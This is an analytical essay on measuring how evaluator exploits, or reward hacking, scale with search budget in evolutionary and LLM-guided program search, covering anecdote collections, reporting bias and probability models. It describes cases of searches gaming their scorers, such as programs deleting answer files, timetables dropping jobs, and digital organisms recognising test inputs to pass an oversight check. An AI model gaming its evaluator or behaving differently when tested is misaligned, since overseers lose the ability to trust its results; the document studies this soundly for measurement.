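# Measuring how exploit discovery scales with evolutionary search budget

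## What evolutionary search is and what could be counted

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good solutions to a problem. The search keeps a set of candidates, makes altered copies, scores the copies with an evaluator (a program that returns a number for each candidate) and builds on the high scorers. Engineers have used it on robot gaits, electronic circuits and timetables, and more recently on computer code.

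The evaluator's score is a proxy for what the experimenter wants, and the two can diverge. Practitioners have long shared stories about candidates that earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task. Whether such exploits become more frequent or worse with a larger search budget is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

### The loop

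The idea of evolutionary search dates back to the 1950s, and several schools of it developed from the 1960s on. Eiben and Schoenauer's short introduction to the field, *Evolutionary Computing*, reduces them all to one scheme. In an invented example, a workshop has 100 jobs and a few machines, and the experimenter wants a timetable that finishes all the jobs as early as possible.

1. Initial population. The search creates, say, 50 timetables, usually at random. Most are bad.
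2. Scoring. The evaluator works out when each timetable would finish and divides 100 jobs by the hours taken, so a ten-hour timetable scores 10.
3. Selection. The search picks parents, favouring high scores. In tournament selection, the most common rule, it draws a few timetables at random, keeps the best of the few, and repeats the draw until it has enough.
4. Variation. Mutation changes one parent slightly, for instance by moving a job to another machine. Recombination splices two parents together.
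5. Next generation. The evaluator scores the children, and they replace some or all of the old timetables. The loop then goes back to selection until the budget runs out.

The score is the only information the loop uses about a candidate. The loop also spreads whatever scores well. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that under some selection rules, a single "super-individual" can take over the population in a very short time. Many versions are elitist, meaning they never discard the best candidate so far, and in those a candidate with a falsely high score stays until something beats it. The loop is also random at almost every step. Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run "meaningless" and say that a typical analysis covers more than 15 independent runs, each from its own random starting point.

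In LLM-guided program evolution, the candidates are computer programs, and a large language model writes the variations. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced one such system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch prompts the model with two earlier programs, favouring high scorers, and the model writes a new version. The evaluator runs that version, and a database stores it if its output is valid. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model. FunSearch's successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, because it uses stronger models and gives them more context. *OpenEvolve* (2025) announced an open-source implementation of the same design, and researchers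 outside Google have since run many of their experiments on it.

### What counts as an exploit

Suppose the workshop's evaluator checks that no job appears twice in a timetable but not that all 100 jobs appear. A timetable that leaves out 20 jobs finishes early, and the evaluator still credits it with 100, so it outscores timetables that include every job. The missing check is the loophole, and the timetable is an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator while failing the intended task.

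A timetable that runs all 100 jobs but takes twelve hours is merely a poor solution, and its low score is correct. Another timetable might be surprising but valid, leaving one machine idle for the first hour, which looks like a mistake, yet finishing all 100 jobs sooner than any plan the foreman could draw up. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of practitioners' anecdotes, similarly separates cases in which the search exceeded the experimenter's expectations from cases in which the scoring function was badly specified and cases in which the search exploited a bug.

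The example of the dropped jobs resembles a real case. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator of a published benchmark for scheduling database transactions lacks this check. The top-scoring program in the paper's experiments scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

An exploit can arise without intent or cleverness. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which entries a language model should keep in its working memory when space is short. Two of four runs produced programs that scored as high as a model with no space limit. These programs were missing the last few characters of a line of code, which cut a ranked list down to its top entries, so they kept everything, and the evaluator did not check the length of the list. The omission looks like an ordinary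 mistake that selection happened to reward.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a high score can also come from overfitting to the evaluator. A program tuned to the particular test cases may do the task, but less well than its score suggests. How large that shortfall must be for the program to count as an exploit is a matter of convention, and an experimenter has to settle it before counting exploits.

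### Why the trend matters

It is well established that exploits happen, but the more important claim, that a proxy drifts further from the goal the harder one optimizes it, is disputed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this trend in the usual way, with the proxy rising throughout training while the true reward first rises and then drops. One of its opening examples comes from evolutionary search, which was meant to design an oscillator but instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

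Their formal definition is worth setting beside the picture. Write J₁ for the value of a candidate by one measure and J₂ for its value by the other. The pair of measures is hackable if there are two candidates π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the two measures disagree about which candidate is better. This condition either holds for a given task or fails for it. It holds equally for a search of ten evaluations and a search of ten million, and gives no hint of how soon either would meet the offending candidate. The circuit does not help with that either, being one case at one budget. To test the trend, someone has to hold the task fixed, vary the amount of search and count exploits against a denominator, meaning the number of runs or evaluations in which an exploit could have appeared and been noticed. Published collections of cases seldom come with one.

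### Budget is not one number

A search that keeps a fixed population of N candidates and replaces all of them in each of G generations makes N × G evaluations per run, or N × G × R over R independent runs. The same total can come from a wide search, with many candidates and few generations, or a deep one, with few candidates and many generations. *Optimising Optimisers with Push GP* (2019), for instance, uses four combinations that each total 1,000 evaluations: 50 candidates for 20 iterations, 25 for 40, 5 for 200, and a single candidate for 1,000.

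How a search divides its budget between population size and generations affects what it finds. In *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE*, Haut, Basin and colleagues (2026) evolved mathematical formulas to fit data. Every run had 15 minutes, or around 600 million evaluations, so a population ten times larger ran for a tenth of the generations. Populations of 1,000, which ran for some 600,000 generations, often recovered one test formula that larger populations rarely found. Another formula was found consistently only with populations of 5 or 10 million. Haut and colleagues suspect that the first problem needs long refinement and the second needs broad coverage. Exploits may well behave in the same way, with larger populations better at finding loopholes that one lucky variation can hit, and more generations better at finding those that take a chain of small improvements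 to reach. If so, increasing one could raise the exploit rate while increasing the other leaves it flat.

The number of independent runs is a third axis. Romera-Paredes and colleagues needed many runs to make a legitimate discovery, since only 4 of 140 FunSearch experiments found their record-breaking solution to a problem about sets of points in eight dimensions. Most experimenters would miss an exploit that rare, because researchers usually run an LLM-guided method once and sometimes up to three times, according to Oved and colleagues.

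The formula N × G often does not apply to the LLM-guided systems. The example settings in the OpenEvolve announcement are 1,000 iterations, a population of 500 and five islands (subpopulations that evolve separately). The population there is a store of past programs from which the system draws parents, and each iteration proposes a new program. Doubling the store changes which programs survive to become parents but adds no evaluations.

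The meaning of "evaluation" varies from paper to paper. Here, as in most work, it means one scoring of one candidate. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) instead counts each test case separately, so 100 candidates on 100 test cases make 10,000 evaluations per generation rather than 100. AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages and drop weak ones early, so some evaluations take far less compute than others. It can also evolve programs that are themselves search procedures, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mainly uses this mode. Novikov and colleagues mention giving such a program 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction so far. One evaluation then contains an entire inner search, which could itself find a loophole, and a count of evaluations would miss that effort.

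Search budget can also be counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs and found that one proposed program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. On one task, one method used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of proposals. A method that appears to produce more exploits per proposal may therefore just be using more tokens per proposal.

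### Six meanings of "exploit rate"

The phrase could refer to any of these:

- Discovery hazard: the chance that the next evaluation yields a run's first exploit, given that none has appeared yet.
- Run-level exploit rate: the share of runs in which at least one exploit has appeared by a given budget.
- Winner exploit rate: the share of runs whose best-scoring candidate is an exploit.
- Population share: the share of candidates in a run that are exploits. One can take it over the whole log or, as below, one generation at a time.
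- Number of distinct exploits: how many different ones the search has found, with copies counted once. The experimenter must decide what makes two exploits different, and using a different loophole is the clearest criterion.
- Severity: how far the evaluator's score overstates performance on the intended task.

In the workshop example, one run might use 1,000 evaluations, with 50 timetables in each of 20 generations. Severity is the evaluator's score divided by the number of jobs the timetable actually completes per hour.

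For the first six generations, every timetable is valid. At evaluation 320, a mutation drops ten jobs. The other 90 take nine hours, but the evaluator still counts 100 jobs, so it scores the timetable at 100/9, or about 11.1 jobs per hour, instead of the true rate of 90/9, or 10. The best valid timetable already scores 12.5, but the exploit scores above average, so selection copies it. Over the following generations, valid timetables improve and replace the copies. At evaluation 990, a mutation exploits a second loophole: the evaluator accepts jobs that start before time zero. The new timetable needs ten hours for its 100 jobs but appears to finish at the end of hour one, so it scores 100 when its true rate is 10.

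| Evaluations so far | Any exploit yet? | Exploits in current generation | Best candidate so far | Distinct exploits | Highest severity so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | no | 0 of 50 | honest | 0 | – |
| 500 | yes | 20 of 50 | honest | 1 | 1.1 |
| 800 | yes | 5 of 50 | honest | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | yes | 2 of 50 | exploit | 2 | 10 |

Between evaluations 500 and 1,000, the population share of exploits falls from 40% to 4%, but the number of distinct exploits doubles and severity rises ninefold. The timetable that the workshop would adopt also changes from a legitimate one to one that relies on an exploit. An experimenter who tracked only the population share would wrongly conclude that the problem was going away without intervention.

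Copying can just as easily inflate the population share. In one of the transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited for their token study, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Counting the programs that use an exploit would give a very large number for what may have been a single discovery.

The discovery hazard and the two run-level rates require more than one run. Suppose the workshop repeats the search until it has ten runs, and four of them produce their first exploit within 500 evaluations and one more does so by 1,000. The run-level exploit rate rises from 40% to 50%. The discovery hazard falls by at least half, because the first 500 evaluations produced four first exploits among ten runs, and the next 500 produced one among the six runs that did not yet have any. The run-level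 rate can never fall as the budget grows, because a run that has produced an exploit stays counted. A rising rate is therefore weak evidence that longer searches become more prone to exploits, and the hazard is a better measure of that.

All six numbers also depend on someone inspecting the programs, because a run that nobody inspects is counted as clean. Inspection can be laborious. For example, in the token study, Oved and colleagues had to re-execute programs from the transaction-scheduling runs to find out how many transactions each one placed. They note that logging one coverage figure per candidate during the search would have made all those re-executions unnecessary.

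## Collections of cases reported by practitioners

Much of the public record of exploits in evolutionary search consists of stories that practitioners have contributed to collections. Two widely cited collections are the article by Lehman and colleagues and a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept since 2018. They show that exploits happen in many kinds of system, but they cannot show how often exploits happen or whether a larger search budget brings more of them, because nobody recorded the runs in which no exploit turned up.

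### How the cases were gathered

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who run evolution on computers. From 90 submissions, they chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of over 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the article, so most of the anecdotes are first-hand accounts.

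Many of the anecdotes have nothing to do with exploits. The article arranges them under 27 titles, some covering several anecdotes. Only 11 titles are in the two categories about flaws in the scoring or the simulation. The other 16 are about valid but unexpected solutions or resemblances to biology. If each flaw counts separately, the 11 titles contain about 20 cases. About 18 remain after excluding two in which a robot arm with a disabled part found another way to do its task, which is hardly an exploit.

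Krakovna began with existing lists, including an early version of Lehman's article, and invited submissions through an online form. The list covers all kinds of AI systems, and Krakovna calls the exploits "specification gaming". In the announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Krakovna asked for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. Krakovna checks submissions against that definition. A copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024 has 62 entries. About 25 come from evolutionary search, and most of the rest come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

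The number of entries in such a list is a poor measure of trends, because it depends on publicity and on how much time people put into the list. This one had 30 entries when it went online in April 2018, and Krakovna commented under the announcement that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. It had around 60 two years later, when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described it to a wider audience. The copy from 2024 has only a couple more, and none of its entries dates from after 2021. This slowdown probably doesn't mean that AI systems almost stopped gaming their specifications around 2020.

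A newer paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, comes closer to providing a rate. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months and interviewed them. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments. The paper calls reward hacking, its term for exploits, "a frequent failure pattern", even though an automated critic checked each setup for known loopholes before the search began. One participant said that often, when they thought the search was doing well, "it was cheating". In another participant's experiment, the search created a new type of list with its own definition of length.

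Bäuerle and colleagues do not say how many of their 2,300 experiments contained an exploit, but they logged every experiment's evaluator and candidates, so someone with access to the logs could count the experiments that did. Lehman and colleagues report exploits but not a denominator, so neither source gives an exploit rate.

### What the cases record about budget

None of the exploit stories in the article by Lehman and colleagues includes a number of generations, a population size or a number of runs, though a few give a rough indication of search effort. Robert Feldt expected that evolving a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier would take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect scores "almost immediately". The controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

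In another case, the evaluator compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. After "several generations", many perfect scores appeared at once. All of them came from a single discovery. One candidate had deleted the files, and without them the evaluator gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers.

Robots in the video game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. This suggests that a high proportion of runs found the exploit, but the account doesn't include the number of runs. Peter Krcah's simulated creatures, bred to jump as high as possible, only "occasionally" evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving.

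The article contains one exact generation count. Adrian Thompson's circuit could tell two tones apart after 5,000 generations, but Lehman and colleagues classify this as a valid surprise rather than an exploit. The article also gives a rate for digital organisms, reporting that about half of the replicate populations evolved a complex logical function. The experimenters counted these populations because they were studying that function. Exploits were usually an obstacle to the research, so researchers had little reason to count them.

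Krakovna's spreadsheet has columns for a description, the authors, the original source and the person who supplied the example. It has no column for search budget, and none of the descriptions includes one.

The stories are more informative about what happened after the experimenter closed a loophole. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing in response. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, and some still passed the test until a further fix stopped them. In another story, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon placed all the atoms at the same point. Physicists corrected the energy model,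 and the next search violated a different physical law.

These sequences show that closing one loophole in an evaluator can leave others open. They do not show that exploits accumulate as a search gets longer, because each fix changed the evaluator and therefore the task.

### From a run to a published case

An exploit reaches a collection only if someone makes the run, the exploit arises, and someone notices it, remembers it and submits it. An editor then has to select it. For runs with a search budget of b, one can write

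C(b) = R(b) × p(b) × q(b).

For a given search budget, the expected number of published cases is C = Rpq, counting at most one case per run. R is the number of runs made with that budget, p is the probability that a run finds an exploit, and q is the probability that an exploit from such a run gets through all the later steps to publication. The scaling question is about p, but a collection can provide at most C. Because the published cases do not state their budgets, it provides only the sum of C over all budgets.

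Both R and q probably change with budget. Short runs use little compute, so people make more of them, often to debug the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues plot one participant's experiments on a single problem, which progressed from short runs to runs of several days as the setup improved. If other users work the same way, evaluators in short runs have loopholes that are fixed before the long runs begin. Users can also abort a run when they spot an exploit, which makes it short. Anyone comparing short and long experiments in the AlphaEvolve logs would have to correct for both effects, or long searches could look safer than they are.

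The chance of noticing an exploit could rise or fall with budget. Feldt became suspicious because the landings were nearly perfect, and Krcah looked more closely at creatures whose jumps had improved almost tenfold. If longer searches find more severe exploits, their extreme scores will make them easier to spot. But longer searches also leave more to inspect. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in one experiment, many of them thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians relied mainly on score charts and pictures of the results. They checked a new experiment several times on the first day, and after that about once a day or less. They could easily have missed an exploit that appeared on the fourth day with an unremarkable score.

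Practitioners can also suspect an exploit where there is none. Babak Hodjat's team found an evolved solution that seemed too small to work and suspected a bug in the scoring. They tested it on every possible input, and it was correct.

Memory and publishing conventions also distort the record. Some of the anecdotes date from the 1990s, more than twenty years before the article appeared. After that long, people are less likely to remember an exploit they fixed in ten minutes during a trial run than one that ruined a month of computation, so the collection may overrepresent long runs. Lehman and colleagues add that journals expect authors to report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one.

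At the last step, an editor who wants a varied collection has little reason to include the same exploit twice. If ten laboratories had each submitted a robot that fell over instead of walking, the article would probably have included one or two of them. This selection makes the most common exploits look about as common as the rarest.

### Why the denominator matters

Suppose all 32 anecdotes were exploits, each came from a different run, and practitioners reported every exploit they found. If they had made 320 runs, the run-level exploit rate would be 10%. If they had made 3.2 million, it would be 0.001%. The collection would be the same in both cases. Incomplete reporting adds more uncertainty. If only one exploit in a thousand reached the collection, the 3.2 million runs would have contained 32,000 exploits, a rate of 1%.

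Even in a much better collection than any that exists, the trend would be no easier to recover than the rate, because uneven reporting can hide a change in the discovery hazard. In two hypothetical scenarios, practitioners have made 5,000 runs of 2,000 evaluations each, and every published case states whether the run's first exploit appeared in the first or second half of the run. In the first scenario, the discovery hazard is flat. In the second, it doubles in the second half of the run, but practitioners watch that half less closely, so an exploit that appears there is half as likely to be reported.

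| | Flat hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First exploits in the first half | 2,000 (40% of 5,000 runs) | 2,000 (40% of 5,000 runs) |
| First exploits in the second half | 1,200 (40% of the 3,000 clean runs) | 2,400 (80% of the 3,000 clean runs) |
| Share published, first half | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Share published, second half | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Published cases | 20 early, 12 late | 20 early, 12 late |

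By the end, 64% of runs in the first world and 88% in the second have produced an exploit, yet the two collections are identical. A falling hazard could also produce the same collection. If only 20% of the clean runs produced an exploit in the second half, there would be 600 late exploits, and publishing one in 50 of them would again give 12 published cases. Telling these worlds apart requires knowing how reporting changes over the course of a run, which a collection doesn't show.

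Medicine has the same problem with reports of suspected side effects, which doctors and patients in the United States submit voluntarily. According to openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, a guide to data from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether anyone reports an event depends partly on how long the drug has been on the market and on publicity about the event. The guide attributes increases in total reports to better reporting, and notes that a common drug may collect more reports simply because more people take it. The FDA warns that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence" of side effects. The disclaimer for its new reporting system, quoted in Fiscus's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, also rules out using the reports to measure changes over time or to compare products.

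That system held more than 32 million reports when it opened to the public in March 2026. Drug regulators value such reports because they can reveal a side effect that nobody had looked for. But even a collection that large can't show how common the side effect is. That requires following a known number of patients, and the equivalent for evolutionary search is auditing a known number of runs.

Even with denominators, adding up all the exploits would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) is a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models. Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish several mechanisms called reward hacking and write that these "should not be pooled into one rate". A system may exploit a learned reward, exploit the tests, manipulate its environment, or neglect qualities that nobody measures.

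GenProg, an evolutionary tool that repairs faulty programs, produced two different kinds of exploit. In one case, it was meant to repair a sorting program but made the program return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. In the other, a program tampered with the evaluator's surroundings by deleting the answer files. The first kind of exploit might take one small edit and appear early in most runs, while the second might need a rarer combination of edits. A discovery rate pooled across both kinds would then depend largely on which kinds of loophole the experimenter's tasks contained.

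Ulurmak and Kurban want reports of reward hacking to state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code. They also ask whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. The anecdotes often include this last detail but seldom any of the others.

### Can overlap between lists reveal the missing cases?

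Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If the first catch has n₁ animals, the second has n₂, and m of those already carry a mark, the population is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The reasoning is that the marked share of the second catch should match that of the whole population. In principle, two lists of exploits could serve as the two catches, and the formula would estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list.

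The article by Lehman and colleagues has about 20 cases under its exploit headings, or 21 with Thompson's circuit, which Krakovna's list counts as an exploit. The 2024 copy of the spreadsheet has about 25 evolutionary cases, 17 of which are also in the article. The formula therefore estimates a total of 21 × 25 / 17, or about 31 exploits. The two lists together contain 29 different cases, so only two exploits in the history of the field would be missing from both. That is implausible, because Lehman and colleagues alone turned down dozens of submissions, some of which were presumably exploits.

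The estimate fails because the formula assumes that the two catches are independent, and Krakovna's list drew on the article. The spreadsheet credits 14 of the 17 shared cases to the article. Leaving out all 14 reduces the second catch to 11 cases, of which 3 are shared, and raises the estimate to 77. This may overcorrect, because the spreadsheet also credits six of the 14 to another person, and those six might have reached the list without the article. Putting them back gives 40. The data are not enough to choose among 31, 40 and 77. The estimate of 77 is also very sensitive to the number of shared cases, and with two instead of three it would have been about 116.

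Even without the copied entries, the lists would not be independent, because a funny or spectacular exploit is more likely to enter both. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also cannot detect exploits that nobody noticed, since they have no chance of entering either list. Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of exploits, not the rate per run, because the number of runs is unknown.

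### What the cases can establish

The collections contain many well-documented cases of evolutionary search exploiting its evaluator, and one is enough to show that this can happen. The quality of the evidence varies between cases. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked, and many of Krakovna's entries point to published papers. But her entry about an image classifier that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive is based on a Hacker News comment.

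The cases also include exploits from simulated creatures, repaired programs, molecular models and game-playing agents, so they cannot all be due to one careless laboratory or one badly written simulator.

Feldt's case is the most useful one on search budget. It shows that a very short search can be enough to find an exploit, so exploits do not appear only after long optimization. It does not show that short searches usually find exploits, or that a longer search on the same simulator would have found more. A case with a stated budget would show more precisely how much search was enough, in one instance, to find a particular loophole.

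Krakovna's list is a risky basis for comparing algorithms. Roughly 25 of its 62 entries involve evolutionary search, but that proportion reflects how many people used each method and how many of them sent in examples. A method's absence from the list is equally weak evidence that it produces few exploits. The 2024 copy has no case from LLM-guided program evolution, yet two years later Bäuerle and colleagues described exploits as frequent with that method.

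The collections were made for other purposes, so these limits are not failures. Krakovna offered the list as a resource for safety research and discussion. Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve true stories, show that digital evolution can be creative, and teach practitioners to distrust their own scoring functions. They also conclude from the many examples that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". That judgement deserves some weight because more than 50 experienced researchers share it, but the number of examples cannot establish it, and it covers surprises of every kind, not only exploits.

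They also suggest surveying practitioners about how often evolution surprises them. Such a survey could ask each respondent how many runs they made in the past year, how large those runs were, how many they inspected and how many of those contained an exploit. The answers would depend on memory, but they could be used to estimate the share of inspected runs that contained an exploit.

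## What probability theory predicts as the budget grows

A larger search should find more exploits even if the search method is no better at finding them, because every evaluation is another chance to hit a loophole. Probability theory predicts how large this increase should be. The obvious candidate to explain any further increase is selection, which can move a run toward or away from a loophole.

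### One loophole, independent draws

Suppose an evaluator has a single loophole, and each evaluation hits it with probability p regardless of what came before. A run gets through n evaluations without an exploit with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one exploit is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues gave each search method 8,000 proposed programs per task, as 40 runs of 200. If p is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, then F is 7.7% with 8,000 evaluations, 55% with 80,000, and over 99.9% with 800,000. Finding the exploit goes from unlikely to almost certain, even though the discovery hazard stays at 0.00001 throughout.

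While np is well below 1, F is roughly np, so doubling the budget roughly doubles the chance of finding an exploit. At larger budgets the curve flattens, because most runs already have an exploit. With a flat hazard, the run-level exploit rate can therefore never grow faster than the budget. A convenient check for a flat hazard is to plot −ln(1 − F), the negative logarithm of the share of clean runs, against n. If the hazard is flat, the plot is a straight line, which in this example passes through 0.08, 0.8 and 8. The line bends upwards if the hazard rises and downwards if it falls.

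In this model, dividing the budget among several runs doesn't change the overall chance of finding an exploit. One run of 8,000 evaluations has a 7.7% chance of finding at least one, and so do 40 runs of 200 taken together, although each short run has only a 0.2% chance.

The probability model fits best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N independent answers to a question and a scoring program picks one. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, this method can only return something the language model could already have written, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the exploit is to appear in each answer and on the number of answers.

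Finding no exploit at one budget is weak evidence that none will appear at a budget a hundred times larger. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this for best-of-N. If two scoring programs are equally reliable except among the top share δ of scores, the expected quality of the winning answer differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of quality. That factor is the formula for F with δ in place of p. A flaw that affects only the top 0.001% of scores therefore hardly changes the expected quality until N approaches 100,000. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the largest sample drawn.

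### Several loopholes

An evaluator can have many loopholes, some much easier to hit than others. If an evaluation hits loophole i with probability p_i, the expected number of distinct exploits after n evaluations is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n],

with the sum running over all loopholes. The table shows the result for three loopholes with probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001.

| Evaluations | Expected distinct exploits | New exploits per evaluation since the previous row | Chance of at least one exploit |
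|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.0064 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 0.0001 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 0.000001 | over 99.9% |

Each hundredfold increase in the budget adds about one exploit, so the count grows with the logarithm of n and new finds become rarer. The run-level exploit rate depends almost entirely on the easiest loophole and passes 99.9% within 1,000 evaluations. An experimenter who tracked only that rate would miss the exploits found later. Closing the easiest loophole cuts the hazard by a factor of 100, and a run then needs about 10,000 evaluations to get back to a 64% chance of an exploit.

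The growth is logarithmic only because each loophole in the example is a hundred times rarer than the one before. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the general case, in which balls are thrown at infinitely many boxes with unequal chances of being hit. Boxes correspond to loopholes, balls to the search budget, and occupied boxes to the distinct exploits found. The expected number of occupied boxes always grows more slowly than the number of balls, n. If the chance of hitting the j-th box declines as j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the number of occupied boxes grows as n^α and the chance that the next ball lands in a new box falls as n^(α−1). With α = 1/2, a budget a hundred times larger yields ten times as many distinct exploits. The number of distinct exploits can therefore grow quite fast even if the search never gets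 better at finding them.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a similar model for security flaws in software. The discovery rate is proportional to n^(−a), so the total number of flaws found levels off if a is above 1 and keeps growing if a is below 1. From earlier studies they took values of 2 to 4 for a simple program that tests software with randomly altered inputs, and about 0.4 for people who hunt flaws for a reward. They interpret a low value as a sign of a creative tester, who still finds new kinds of flaw after the easy ones are gone. By analogy, a language model that writes variations might keep finding loopholes after random mutation has stopped finding them. This is a guess, since neither estimate comes from evolutionary search, and it would apply only to evaluators with many loopholes.

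### When a falling hazard comes from mixing tasks

Pooling results from several tasks can make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant in every one of them. Suppose half of the runs are on a task with p = 0.001 and half on a task with p = 0.00001. The pooled hazard starts at the average, about 0.0005. By 10,000 evaluations, nearly every run on the easier task has produced an exploit, so the remaining clean runs are almost all on the harder task. The pooled hazard has then fallen fiftyfold, to about 0.00001.

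In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out when such mixtures produce a power law. Earlier researchers had let language models attempt each problem in a set k times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of k. This was puzzling because the chance that every attempt at a single problem fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

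This happens because of the problems with a very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law k^(−b) if the density of p across problems behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If p is spread evenly from zero upwards, b is 1. If p follows a beta distribution, b is the distribution's first parameter. If no problem has a p below some positive minimum, the decline is close to exponential and there is no power law.

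Their data cover 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests used in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse. Jailbreaking is the closer analogue to exploit discovery, because an attempt succeeds by finding a flaw. Most of the models followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B did not, because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, which left no tail of nearly impossible requests.

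For large k, the negative logarithm of the success rate is almost the same as the share of problems still unsolved. For exploits, b = 0.5 would mean that each tenfold increase in budget cuts the number of tasks with no exploit found to about a third. The pooled hazard would fall in proportion to 1/n even if each task's hazard were flat, but mixing flat hazards can never make it rise. A rise in the pooled hazard is therefore better evidence of a real change during the search than a fall is.

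### How selection changes the hazard

Evolutionary search breaks the assumption of independence, because the high scorers among past candidates become the parents of new ones. Suppose that in the workshop example, it takes two edits to exploit the loophole for jobs that start before time zero. One edit packs jobs tightly against the start of the day, which is a valid improvement, and the other then pushes a job past the start. Each edit has a chance of 0.001 per evaluation. If selection keeps the useful edit, so that all later candidates carry it, the chance of an exploit by evaluation n is approximately

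F(n) = 1 − (1 + 0.001n) e^(−0.001n).

The chance of finding the two-edit exploit is 0.5% after 100 evaluations, 26% after 1,000 and over 99.9% after 10,000. Between 100 and 1,000 evaluations, the budget grows tenfold and the chance grows more than fiftyfold. A constant hazard cannot produce this increase, but here the hazard starts near zero and climbs towards 0.001. If the search made each candidate from scratch, both edits would have to appear at once, and the chance after 1,000 evaluations would be only 0.1%.

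The chance of finding an exploit now depends heavily on how the budget is divided. With 10,000 evaluations in total, 100 runs of 100 have a 37% chance of producing at least one exploit, and 10 runs of 1,000 have a 95% chance. A single run of 10,000 is almost certain to produce one.

Selection helps only if it rewards the intermediate step. If a timetable with one of the two edits scores badly, the search discards it, and both edits have to occur together. If each edit has a probability of 0.001, two simultaneous edits take a million evaluations on average, and three take a billion. Goldberg and Deb make a similar point in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. When a population has lost a useful combination of features, the time mutation takes to restore it grows exponentially with the number of features. Two loopholes that need the same number of edits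 can therefore take very different numbers of evaluations to find, depending on whether selection rewards the intermediate steps.

A run can also move away from a loophole. Early timetables are chaotic, and an edit may easily drop a job by accident. Once the population has settled on a good valid timetable, its offspring may be close copies that rarely come near the loophole. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.0001 and shrinks exponentially, to about 37% of its previous value every 2,000 evaluations. Over an endless run, the hazards add up to 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2, so the chance of ever finding an exploit is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. A run of 20,000 evaluations nearly reaches that limit. Splitting the same budget into ten fresh runs of 2,000 gives a 72% chance of finding at least one exploit, because each run goes through the risky early phase again.

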